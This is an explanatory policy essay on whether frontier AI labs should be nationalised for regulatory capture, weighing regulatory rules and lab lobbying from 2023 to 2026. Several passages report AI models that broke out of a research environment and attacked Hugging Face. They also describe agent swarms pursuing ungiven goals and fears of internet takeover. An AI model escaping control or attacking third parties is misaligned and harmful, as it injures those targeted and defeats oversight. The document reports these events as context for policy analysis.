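# Nationalising leading AI labs as a response to regulatory capture

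## The proposal, and what nationalising an AI lab would mean

Nationalisation transfers ownership of a company, and the control that goes with it, to the state. Since 2023 several writers and politicians, most of them American, have called on governments to nationalise frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best-known labs are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind.

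At the end of 2026, all of these labs are privately owned. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent company is publicly traded. Investors own OpenAI and Anthropic, and both filed for stock-market listings in June 2026, according to the technologists Schneier and Sanders in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Both companies partly separate ownership from control. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of Anthropic's board. In theory, these arrangements bind the companies to put their mission before profit, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that anyone believes the companies work that way.

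The labs mostly sell access to models that run on computers they control. Their cheapest competition comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many of these are Chinese, and in July 2026 one of them, Kimi K3, came close to the performance of the best American models. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, responded with a joint letter asking the US government to leave open-weight AI unrestricted. Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), critics accused the company of trying to shield its own business from competition, and Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban. The labs' positions are disputed. Five days earlier, Axios had run a story headlined *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), in which an OpenAI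 spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". Lambert and Xu (2026), who defend open models in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, feared that new rules could ban open source even if nobody intended it.

### The conditional

The suspicion behind this quarrel is regulatory capture, the shaping of public rules by an industry's influence to serve that industry instead of the public. One possible answer to it takes the form of a conditional:

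> If frontier labs use warnings about danger to win restrictions that shut out their competitors, the state should take those labs into public ownership.

A restriction here means any rule or agreement that limits who may develop, release or use advanced AI, such as a licensing law or a ban on publishing model weights.

The proposal to nationalise leading AI labs in response to regulatory capture has no known author. People who worry about capture in AI usually ask for lighter rules or for protection of open models, and people who want public ownership usually want it for other reasons. The proposal is a reconstruction that combines the two debates.

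The proposal appeals because the labs' claim to their rent, the profit that exists only because rivals are kept out, looks weak whether or not the danger is real. If advanced AI is so dangerous that only a few organisations should build it, the government has closed a market for the public's safety, and it is hard to see why a few private shareholders should collect the rent. If the danger is exaggerated, the labs got their protection on false grounds, and their claim is weaker still. This does not by itself justify nationalisation, because the government could also repeal the restriction, or tax the rent away and leave the shares where they are.

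The wording also leaves some choices open. "Use warnings to win restrictions" could mean asking for a rule or getting one. It could cover only cynical warnings or sincere ones too, although a lab might lobby for the same licensing law in the same words whether it was frightened or greedy. The phrase "those labs" is also awkward, because a restriction on newcomers benefits every established company, including any that opposed it. If the state took over only the lab that lobbied, its established rivals would stay privately owned and still be protected from newcomers.

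Some existing proposals also combine restrictions on AI development with public ownership. *Should we nationalize AI development*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the US government ban private companies from building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities in every area) and hire their researchers into a new agency. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a successful national AI project would probably have to prevent unauthorised development elsewhere by absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones. In both proposals, the state chooses restriction and public ownership together because it fears the technology, whereas under the conditional it takes over the labs in response to their request for restrictions.

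### Other grounds for a takeover

The oldest argument for nationalising AI labs is that AI is dangerous. Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, argued in Politico in 2023 that nationalisation was the way to control AI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national-security journalist Ackerman (2026) described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. As evidence, Ackerman cited a draft federal bill that Anthropic supports. On Ackerman's reading, the bill would set the threshold for regulators to block a model at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), a longer version of the column, added that the owners should get no compensation. It proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

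Ackerman comes closer to the capture argument than most. The column reports a common suspicion that the labs make apocalyptic forecasts to inflate their value before listing their shares, and leaves open whether insiders are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. But Ackerman's case for nationalising the labs doesn't depend on whether they have lobbied for regulation.

People who predict state control also start from danger, though they don't necessarily favour such control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, lists four developments that could push Washington further towards control, none of which is lobbying against competitors: a model that crosses a recognised threshold in fields such as cyberattack or biology, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad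 such as a Chinese breakthrough. It also cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, and interprets this as contingency planning.

Schneier and Sanders would have the government wait until the labs fail commercially before nationalising them. They argue that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while open-source and Chinese competitors a few months behind give away similar products. If investors conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic will never be profitable, the government should take over the failing companies and split each in two. Research would go to something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and computing would run as a utility, perhaps under local or regional ownership. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers'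 pay would come into line with civil service pay.

Financial failure and regulatory capture would seldom both be grounds for nationalising a lab at the same time. Schneier and Sanders expect the labs to fail partly because cheap open models will drive down their prices. A restriction that removed those models would also remove much of the reason to expect failure, so a lab that succeeded at capture might never qualify for the rescue they describe. A lab close to bankruptcy has probably achieved little capture, though it has a strong incentive to try.

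The remaining argument for nationalisation concerns jobs and wealth. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, says that the public should own the labs' models because they were built from humanity's collective work. It adds that if taxpayers have to bail out the industry when its bubble bursts, they should get ownership in return. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, was more guarded. Claw Times quotes him as telling The Atlantic that "some kind of nationalization becomes potentially imperative" if AI displaces so much labour that a handful of companies run most of the economy.

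Senator Bernie Sanders (not the Sanders who writes with Schneier) proposed the best-known plan of this kind. AI companies would pay a tax in stock, and the shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). The fund's stake would be 50 percent, according to *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a free-market critique from the R Street Institute.

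Nationalisation may not be necessary if the aim is to share the wealth from AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models how the public's share of AI income affects whether automation can benefit everyone. In the model, raising that share from low to moderate does more than going further to full nationalisation, though this result depends on the model's assumptions. A state can raise the public's share through ordinary taxes or through public assets. Singapore's government, for instance, can spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on the reserves that its public investors manage. Sharing the income would not, however, satisfy people who object to the labs' influence over the rules.

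### Forms of state control

"Nationalisation" can mean several arrangements, which differ in who profits and who makes the decisions. In *What AI nationalization could really look like*, Hammond calls outright ownership, "where you literally buy the company", the bluntest version and thinks it implausible. The table lists the arrangements from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who gets the profits | Who makes the decisions |
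|---|---|---|
| Conditions on contracts | Private shareholders | The company, within terms that the government sets as a customer |
| Minority stake | Private shareholders, apart from the state's percentage | The company's board; the state has whatever votes its shares carry, sometimes none |
| Share with a veto | Private shareholders | The board, except on listed matters that the state can block |
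| Public corporation | The state, or the corporation itself if it reinvests | A board that the government appoints, at some distance from daily politics |
| Government agency | The treasury, if there are any profits | Officials under the executive, on a budget that the legislature votes |

Contracts give a government more power than their place in the table suggests. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites new federal procurement standards that require irrevocable rights for the government to use the AI it buys. It concludes that Washington is now choosing which companies help build the systems it will depend on. A dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use showed how far both sides would go over such terms.

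Contracts are one tool of soft nationalisation, the growth of state control over a company that stays privately owned. The Cairo Review describes this control as escalating in stages. The government first seeks information through reporting duties, safety tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then gains a say over whether some training runs and releases go ahead. Next, it builds the lab into its own operations, with classified development, secure facilities and priority access to computing capacity. Seizure comes only if these measures fall short, or in a crisis. The United States was in the early stages in June 2026, when an executive order set up a voluntary route for labs to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The Cairo Review judges that soft nationalisation "is already underway", and that the main contest is over authority to release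 a model, with ownership secondary.

Soft nationalisation only partly addresses regulatory capture. It moves decisions towards the state but leaves the profits with shareholders, who still have good reason to lobby. It may even make lobbying more rewarding. R Street Institute warns that central control leads firms to concentrate on pleasing politicians to keep their protection or procurement contracts. The warning concerns nationalisation in general, but it fits the soft kind best because a government agency has no shareholders to seek protection for, although its managers may still want a bigger budget and no rivals.

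A golden share, which gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, is a narrower instrument. The US government took one in US Steel when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it in 2025, and can use it to block moves such as relocating the headquarters or closing certain plants. A golden share in a frontier lab might let the state stop the release of a model or the sale of the company. Because a veto can only block decisions, it would not let the state order the lab to publish a model or cut a price.

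A public-private partnership falls between a government stake and full public ownership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one that the United States and its allies would run together. Private developers would join the partnership rather than be banned from large training runs, and chipmakers would sell it their most advanced chips first, perhaps eventually selling them to nobody else. The paper acknowledges that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. If private partners kept their share of the profits, they would own part of a monopoly that public policy had created, which is very close to the outcome that critics of capture fear.

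Of the forms in the table, only the public corporation and the agency give the state both ownership and control. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that sells electricity in the American South, funds itself from its revenue, and the president nominates its directors. Schneier and Sanders want government agencies, but the national laboratories they take as a model are mostly hybrids, in which the government owns the sites and pays for the work while contractors employ the scientists and run the work.

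Two other proposals are often grouped with nationalisation, but neither would have the state take over the labs. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) argues for "public AI", in which the state would build and run some layers of the technology itself, such as cloud computing or models, and regulate private AI companies like utilities. The private labs would keep their owners and face a public competitor. The economist Peter Dorman, in Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), prefers purpose trusts, which hold a company for a stated purpose instead of for shareholders. Several trusts with different purposes could coexist, and ownership would pass from private investors to them rather than to the state.

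### Why a stake does not answer capture

The minority stake is the form that American politics has come closest to adopting. In August 2025 the government took just under 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, largely by converting grants into shares, and took no board seat. In June 2026 President Trump extended the idea to AI companies. He described "almost a partnership with the American public" and promised that "the public will become very rich", according to press reports collected in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that all the leading AI companies give the same percentage of their shares to a US sovereign fund, according to Moon's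 *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

The companies have reason to like a small state holding. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, calls it "political insurance", because a slice of equity may cost a lab less than antitrust action, harsh regulation or a forced break-up. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, told an interviewer that momentum was with the people who want to nationalise the labs (Fortune, 2026). An executive who believes that would find 5 percent cheap. Fortune described a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year as "a bailout in a blazer". That seems premature for shares that a company gives away, but a government will find it harder to let a lab fail if it owns part of it.

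A hypothetical example shows how the stake affects regulatory capture. Suppose a rule against open-weight models lets a lab collect an extra $10 billion a year from its customers. If the state owns 5 percent and the lab pays out all its profit, the public receives $500 million and the other shareholders receive $9.5 billion. The lab's incentive to lobby has barely changed, but the government now loses $500 million a year if it repeals the rule. Customers would gain far more from repeal than the treasury would lose, but their gain is spread across millions of bills, while the loss appears in one public account.

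In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier makes the same objection to the senator's much larger stake. He argues that owning shares would give the government a reason to remove regulations and suppress competition. If the fund held shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. This is consistent with Schneier's call to nationalise labs that fail, because the fund would give the public a share of the profits without changing the companies' purpose, whereas the agencies would have a different purpose.

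The financial effect is fairly weak. $42.6 billion is less than 1 percent of what the federal government spends in a year, and no cabinet would rewrite competition policy for the dividends. The political effect could be stronger. If a president has told voters that AI shares will make them rich, a regulator who opens the market to free competitors threatens the wealth those voters were promised. This is still a prediction, because no government has held a stake in a leading American lab for long enough to test it.

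Kalash recognises the conflict and proposes safeguards against it. An independent fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended and no power over model outputs, and the company would get no exemption from antitrust or liability law. These are sensible protections against a government that might interfere with the company or favour it. But they also remove any use the stake might have had against capture, since a shareholder without a vote cannot make the lab publish its weights, license its technology to a rival or stop lobbying.

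A larger stake would not by itself solve the problem, because it would also increase the state's financial interest in the restriction. In the example above, a state that owned the whole lab would collect all $10 billion, twenty times as much as with a 5 percent stake. Full ownership differs because it gives the government the power to decide whether to keep the restriction. The government could open the models to everyone and give up the rent. But the transfer of shares would not prevent it from keeping the restriction, charging the same monopoly price and spending the money.

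## Using safety arguments to restrict competitors: a test and the record

The conditional applies only if frontier labs use warnings about danger to shut out competitors. Critics have accused them of this since 2023, usually on the grounds that the labs would profit from the rules they ask for. This motive is a good reason for suspicion, but scholars of regulatory capture want further evidence.

### What counts as capture

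The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler concluded that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). This contradicted the common assumption that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. An industry might want the state to set up barriers against new companies or suppress substitutes, among other things. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to hold back margarine. For a lab that sells access to its models, free open-weight models are a similar substitute.

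Such efforts can succeed in a democracy because a badly designed rule benefits a few companies enough for each to pay lobbyists, while the losses are spread so widely across the public that hardly anyone loses enough to fight back. Dickinson, a law professor, expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to general law. One can accept this explanation of lobbying without agreeing that legislators should hold back to that extent.

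The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006), distinguishes between narrow and broad meanings of regulatory capture. In the narrow sense, a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency meant to control it. In the broad sense, special interests influence any kind of state intervention, including draft laws. The dispute about AI concerns the broad sense, since the United States has no dedicated AI regulator to capture.

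Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think that scholars diagnose capture too readily. They want anyone alleging capture to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and caused this shift. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, since a captured rule may still leave the public better off than no rule, and abolishing it would then be a mistake. An industry can capture policy by creating barriers to entry, but also by weakening rules, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

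Safety rules attract both people who believe in them and people who profit from them. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of American laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because they gained customers when liquor stores closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to offer. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI, casting the chief executives who called for regulation as the bootleggers. The comparison fits AI slightly awkwardly, because the same company, or even the same person, can both believe in a safety rule and profit from it.

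Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, argues that AI safety rules run a high risk of capture. One reason is that agencies often lack the staff and knowledge to regulate a new technology, so they turn to the industry for guidance. AI labs also hold most of the evidence about what their unreleased models can do, so a legislator who wants to know whether a warning is exaggerated may have to ask the company that issued it.

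### A five-part test

To meet the full description in the conditional, a rule would have to satisfy five conditions:

1. The lab asked for the rule.
2. The rule burdens the lab's rivals more than the lab.
3. The burden on rivals is greater than the evidence of danger supports.
4. A rule that shut out fewer competitors would protect the public about as well.
5. The rule passed because of the lab's influence.

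Suppose a law made every developer spend $20 million a year on safety testing. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The law would cost Anthropic 0.03 percent of its revenue, but it would cost a start-up with revenue of $50 million 40 percent. That satisfies the condition about burden, but the law might still be justified if the start-up's model could help someone make a biological weapon. But if a public laboratory could run the same tests free of charge, the public would get the same protection without losing the start-up, and the $20 million rule would exclude competitors needlessly.

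Some of the conditions are easier to check than others. A lab's requests are often on record, and a bill's text usually shows who would bear the costs. Judging the evidence of danger takes technical knowledge, and reasonable experts disagree. Influence is even harder to judge, because that requires knowing whether the rule would have passed without the lab. A proposal that has not been enacted cannot meet the last condition, so an accuser can show at most attempted capture.

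The list deliberately leaves out motive. A chief executive who sincerely fears open-weight models and persuades Congress to ban them on weak evidence has still closed a market without good reason. Sincerity is also a poor safeguard because people easily believe in dangers when the remedy would make them richer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to list its shares while its chief executive proposed how fast everyone should go.

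Self-interest does not prove capture either. A company that makes seat belts profits from a law requiring them, but the law still saves lives. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece whose full headline calls Amodei's fears convenient for crushing his competition, treats the financial interest as grounds for distrust. That distrust is justified, but it should lead people to examine the rule. Kahn points to restaurants, where big chains probably cope with food-safety rules more easily than small ones, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

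### Licences and disclosure laws, 2023 to 2025

The accusation of regulatory capture first became prominent in the debate over licensing. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. He wanted to exempt small companies and open-source projects below that level. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also called for licences that month. Critics were unconvinced, and in October the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open source.

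The exemption would have protected small companies only as long as they stayed small. A newcomer trying to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would have needed a licence that OpenAI had not needed to build it. The evidence of danger was also thin. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls a high risk in 2023 and 2024 that early laws would impose pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. Anthropic concluded that companies should disclose their safety procedures and test results, and that stricter rules could wait. This suggests that licensing went further than the evidence justified and that a less exclusionary rule was available, although both judgements are easier in hindsight. Two senators included licensing in a legislative framework in September 2023, but Congress never enacted it.

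Disclosure rules became law in California in September 2025, when the governor signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using computing power above a very high threshold. Two weeks after the signing, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

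Sacks's charge of regulatory capture fits SB 53 badly. Anthropic supported the bill, but Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, had been pursuing AI safety legislation since early 2024. The bill's full duties apply only above a revenue threshold, which exempted start-ups but not Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025 by Amodei's account, far above the threshold. Disclosure is also about the mildest duty a safety law can impose, so it is hard to think of an alternative that would exclude fewer competitors. Sacks may have a point only about Anthropic's influence, because Amodei lists SB 53 among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

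Small companies still have reasons to worry. A commentary in Lawfare notes Amodei's repeated wish to spare smaller companies, but warns that definitions written into AI laws may not suit later models. A fixed threshold of computing power could catch modest companies once computing becomes cheap enough. Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, and Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn reports that Amodei pointed to three kinds of exemption in the rules Anthropic has favoured: for companies with low revenue, for companies that spend little on training, and for less capable models.

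These exemptions have different effects. If a start-up with almost no revenue published a very capable model, an exemption based on revenue would cover it, while a rule based on capability would treat it like Google. Sacks addresses this problem in a later version of the argument, which VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote in *AI leaders beg*. He wrote that testing and auditing are fixed costs that a big lab with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build. He would be right if each modified copy of a powerful open model needed its own audit, but most of the objection would disappear if auditing the original were enough.

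### The open-weights dispute of July 2026

The quarrel over Kimi K3 came closest to a straightforward case, because a ban on Chinese open-weight models would have removed the labs' cheapest competitors. The first 25 signatories of the industry letter published it on 24 July. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that the three biggest companies missing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Neither a company's absence nor its signature proves much, since a company gives up almost nothing by signing a letter.

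Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes a serious case for open models. Its signatories argue that these models let companies adapt AI to their own needs and avoid dependence on one supplier, and that defenders against cyberattacks need tools as good as the attackers'. They admit that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. But free models also increase demand for the chips that Nvidia sells and the computers that Microsoft and Amazon rent out, so signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome, as did companies on the other side of the dispute.

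In his reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban. He also wrote that stopping American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and hostile states are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and that a ban would protect American labs from competition. He therefore agreed with the critics that such a ban would satisfy the conditions about burden and evidence. But no lab is known to have asked for one. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August post on Astral Codex Ten by an author who is neutral on the issue, looked for the leader of the campaign against open models and found that "nobody's admitted to it". Most AI safety organisations had stayed quiet.

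Anthropic did ask for stricter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei says distillation lets Chinese developers stay within a few months of the American frontier, so suppressing it would widen American labs' commercial lead as well as the military lead that he says concerns him. The letter's signatories defend distillation as an ordinary technique but accept targeted legal measures against unlawful copying. The US government first restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so that policy did not originate with the labs' warnings.

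The testing rule is the hardest to judge. It applies equally to everyone, but a closed lab that fails a test can add filters or monitor its users, while the publisher of an open model has fewer options because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Amodei calls open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" a public good. According to Astral Codex Ten, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. The rule could therefore exclude the best open models without anyone proposing a ban.

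Whether that would be excessive depends on the danger, and the evidence is mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. But those models came from a closed lab, so the incident supports testing every lab and is little evidence about open weights in particular. Astral Codex Ten also estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which would give defenders some warning. Amodei thinks biology is different, because an attack could take little time to prepare and a defence could take years. He wants testing to settle the question, which is reasonable provided the testers are independent of the labs whose competitors they test.

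### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 both leading labs published plans for federal law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. The company wanted independent testing of powerful models and wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous ones.

The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress was weaker than many people expected. Politico published a leaked draft on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if harm above $1 billion or 50 casualties was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model,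 and it would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the labs' models, but the labs could pay them.

Anthropic's draft bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would not defer to the Commerce Department, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

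Anthropic plainly sought this rule, but little in it would shut out a competitor. Audits would be cheap for start-ups too, and any developer's model would be hard to block. Critics complained that the burden was lighter than the evidence of danger supported, so if this was capture, it was the corrosive kind. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company seeking protection from an executive branch that had already targeted it. That may well explain the drafting, but a bill that protects a company from arbitrary government action can still be too weak to protect the public.

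The draft did not become law, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on preemption. By the end of November its stated position had changed considerably, apparently because of the public criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits.

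### Pacing and the antitrust waiver

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Under his three-step plan, labs would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

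An agreement between labs to delay new models could violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within the labs that cooperation would attract antitrust regulators, and quotes Anthropic asking for official guidance. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had just raised as a possibility.

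Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown already amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, but the suit shows why a lab's lawyers might want written permission before its executives meet competitors.

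Other critics thought the permission itself was the aim. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". A slowdown that made every lab wait equally long between models would suit the leader, because a company three months ahead would stay three months ahead and its rivals could no longer catch up by taking more risks. Amodei wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a limit on only the most advanced companies would let the others catch up. The essay's call for limits on the frontier could mean either arrangement.

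Others also asked for coordination. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. In a letter dated 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI called on the labs to work together to eliminate the risk of catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). These people are Baptists in Yandle's sense, and some of them had asked for coordination before Amodei did.

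The condition about less exclusive alternatives matters most for the waiver. Congress could set the limits by law, which would bind every lab without requiring competitors to negotiate. Regulators could also publish guidance on what companies may discuss. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance. Either approach would probably protect the public about as well as a waiver, with less risk of safety talks turning into talks about prices. A waiver might still be faster, and Amodei's argument depends on there being little time.

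### The proposals of 30 November

On the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the leading labs called for limits within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. VandeHei and Allen report that the plan would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. Sacks again called it regulatory capture.

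Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to prove its safeguards adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, published by The Next Web (2026), reports that they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

The choice of measure would decide which companies the limit restrains. A lab can improve its models by training them to predict more text, which lowers perplexity, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks and may leave perplexity much the same. A limit based on perplexity would restrain labs more if they rely on the first method. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan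 published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. These are good objections, but a lab might also raise them because the measure suited its rival. Outsiders would need comparable figures from all the labs to judge whether that was the reason.

Small companies have less to fear from a limit on only the most advanced AI development than from an audit requirement, because they are nowhere near that limit. It would at first hold back the leaders and let other companies narrow the gap. It would become a barrier to newcomers only if the incumbents had already passed a threshold and newcomers then had to meet a standard of proof that the incumbents had helped to write.

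VandeHei and Allen note that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed work on its next model by six weeks. This makes it less likely that the labs' warnings are pure marketing, though it does not show whether the proposed rules are right. They also report no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The labs had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September.

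### Results

The table applies the test to each rule. "Likely" marks a judgement on which the evidence leans one way without settling the matter.

| Rule | Lab asked for it | Heavier burden on rivals | More than the evidence supports | Less exclusive rule would do | Passed through lab's influence | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licences (2023) | Met | Likely met, for newcomers at the frontier | Likely met | Likely met | Unmet | No |
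| State disclosure laws (2025–26) | Met, by endorsement | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unknown | Yes |
| Ban on open-weight models (July 2026) | Unmet | Met | Likely met | Likely met | Unmet | No |
| Safety tests for open and closed models | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unmet | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | No |
| Antitrust waiver for pacing (September 2026) | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Likely met | Unmet | No |
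| Pacing law and capability limits (November 2026) | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unmet | No |

No rule satisfies all five conditions. The 2023 licences come closest, but the attempt to introduce them failed. The ban on open models would have excluded competitors most, but no lab publicly asked for it. The disclosure laws are the only rules in the table that legislators have enacted, and they mainly burden the large labs. Read strictly, the conditional requires a lab to win the restriction, so it would not justify nationalising any lab at the end of 2026. A looser reading, under which asking is enough, could cover OpenAI for the licences and perhaps Anthropic for the waiver, depending on what one believes about the danger.

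The record is also limited to what became public. Politico's leak showed that a lab's published framework can differ a good deal from the bill it gives legislators, and there may be other drafts that have not leaked.

### Lobbying for weaker rules

Labs have also often opposed strict rules, which complicates the accusation that they want them. In 2023, while Altman was calling for licences in Washington, OpenAI was asking European officials to soften the EU's AI Act, as Time reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. Anthropic asked for changes that softened the bill, then gave it guarded support before the governor vetoed it.

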